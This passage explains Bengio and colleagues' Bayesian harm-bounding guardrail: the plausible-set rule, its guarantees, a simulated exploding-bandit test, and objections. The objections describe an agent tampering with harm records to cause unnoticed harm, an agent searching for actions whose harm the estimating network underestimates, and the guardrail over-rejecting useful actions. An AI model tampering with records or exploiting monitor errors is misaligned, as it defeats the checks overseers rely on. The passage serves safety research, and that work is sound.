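**Plausible set.** The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest harm probability among the theories it kept. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the guardrail drops the dangerous-interaction theory because 0.05 is less than 0.1, and it allows the action. With $\alpha = 0.01$, it keeps that theory and rejects the action.

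### What the theorems guarantee

Both guarantees require a countable set of theories that includes the true one, which must have a prior probability above zero. The guarantee for the largest product also requires the theories to be distinct and the observations to be independent draws from a fixed distribution. Under these conditions, after some number of observations, which the theorem doesn't specify, the true harm probability never exceeds the one the guardrail uses.

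An agent's observations usually depend on what it did before, so the second guarantee is more relevant. If

$$\alpha < \delta \times P(\text{true theory})$$

where $P$ is the prior probability, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the true harm probability never exceeds the highest one in the plausible set, at any time or in any situation. The proof uses the same betting argument as the anytime-valid certificates for internal mechanisms. The inverse of the true theory's posterior can't rise on average, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 20 is at most 1 in 20.

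This condition is demanding. If the true theory has a prior of one in a million and $\delta$ is 5%, $\alpha$ must be below one in 20 million, so the guardrail has to take very unlikely theories into account. Developers also don't know which theory is true, so they have to guess how small its prior might be.

When two theories make the same predictions about everything observed, as the two models of the medical AI do, more data never changes their relative probabilities. A small enough $\alpha$ keeps both, and the guardrail uses the more pessimistic one. The Bayesian bound is therefore narrower than a Manski bound only to the extent that the data or the prior count against the pessimistic theories.

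### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simulated game with ten actions. Each action has ten binary features, and a hidden list specifies which ones earn a reward. An action's average reward is the number of its features on the list, but each reward also includes random noise. If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the game explodes. They set the threshold near the average reward of the best action, so the actions with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. A game lasts at most 25 steps, and they ran 10,000 games.

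There are 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at the start, so the agent can compute its posterior exactly. For a 95% guarantee, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. If $\alpha$ is above about 0.001, the theorem provides no guarantee.

With $\alpha$ close to zero, the plausible-set guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions but little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average harm probability, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. The largest-product guardrail was about as cautious as the plausible-set guardrail with a low $\alpha$, though the game breaks the assumption of independent observations.

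In a separate check without a guardrail, larger values of $\alpha$ led the plausible set to overestimate the true harm probability considerably more often than the theorem guarantees. But most of these overestimates were for safer actions. For actions that really had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, a large $\alpha$ usually led to an underestimate, which is the more serious error.

Even a guardrail with access to the hidden list allowed many explosions when its limit was 10% per action. This is expected, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each cause at least one explosion with probability $1 - 0.9^{25} \approx 93\%$. Like a quantilizer's limit, a limit on each action has to be much stricter than the risk developers would accept overall.

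### Objections and replies

**The truth might not be among the theories.** The guarantee assumes that it is. An anonymous forum post, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, argues that this assumption makes the guarantee circular, because checking whether the set contains an adequate model of the world is most of the safety problem. The post also argues that the bound has no fallback if the assumption fails. The paper that gives the bound does offer a partial fallback: if the truth is missing and observations are independent, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in KL divergence.

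This result is weaker than it sounds, because the closest theory is the one that best predicts the observations as a whole, and it could still badly underestimate the probability of a rare disaster. Several theories can also be equally close. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin when the only theories with any prior probability are that it favors heads or that it favors tails by the same amount. The posterior then swings forever between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other. They hope that future bounds will work with partial explanations, so that no single theory has to be right about everything.

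**Someone has to define and record harm.** Suppose two theories differ only in that one predicts when harm occurs and the other predicts when harm is recorded. Their predictions match as long as the records are accurate, so data can't separate them. If the records fail, the data will favour the theory about records, and an agent could cause harm unnoticed by tampering with them. Bengio and colleagues reply that a small $\alpha$ will probably keep both theories in the plausible set until the first failure. If tampering counts as harm under the true theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt. For safety rules written in ordinary language, they suggest learning a probability distribution over possible interpretations, but leave this as an open problem.

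**The computation is only approximate.** Nobody can calculate exact posteriors over rich theories of the world, so Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to estimate them. *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* points out that such estimates can converge on the true posteriors as computing power grows, so more powerful hardware could make the guardrail safer. But the theorems don't cover the errors that remain. An agent that searches hard for actions the guardrail will allow might find ones whose harm the network underestimates, which Bengio and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. The rule with the stronger guarantee also uses the plausible set, which is much harder to approximate than the posterior.

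**Caution can block useful actions.** Some simple theories predict that a harmless action is harmful, and no amount of data will rule them out. For example, a theory might match everything observed so far but predict that a drug will become poisonous next year, and a small $\alpha$ can keep it in the plausible set until then. Bengio and colleagues suggest letting the agent learn from a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, but they have no bound yet on how many useful actions the guardrail would reject. Rejecting every action can also be unsafe. The bandit agent simply stops if the guardrail forbids all ten actions, but a doctor who withholds both treatments may harm the patient.
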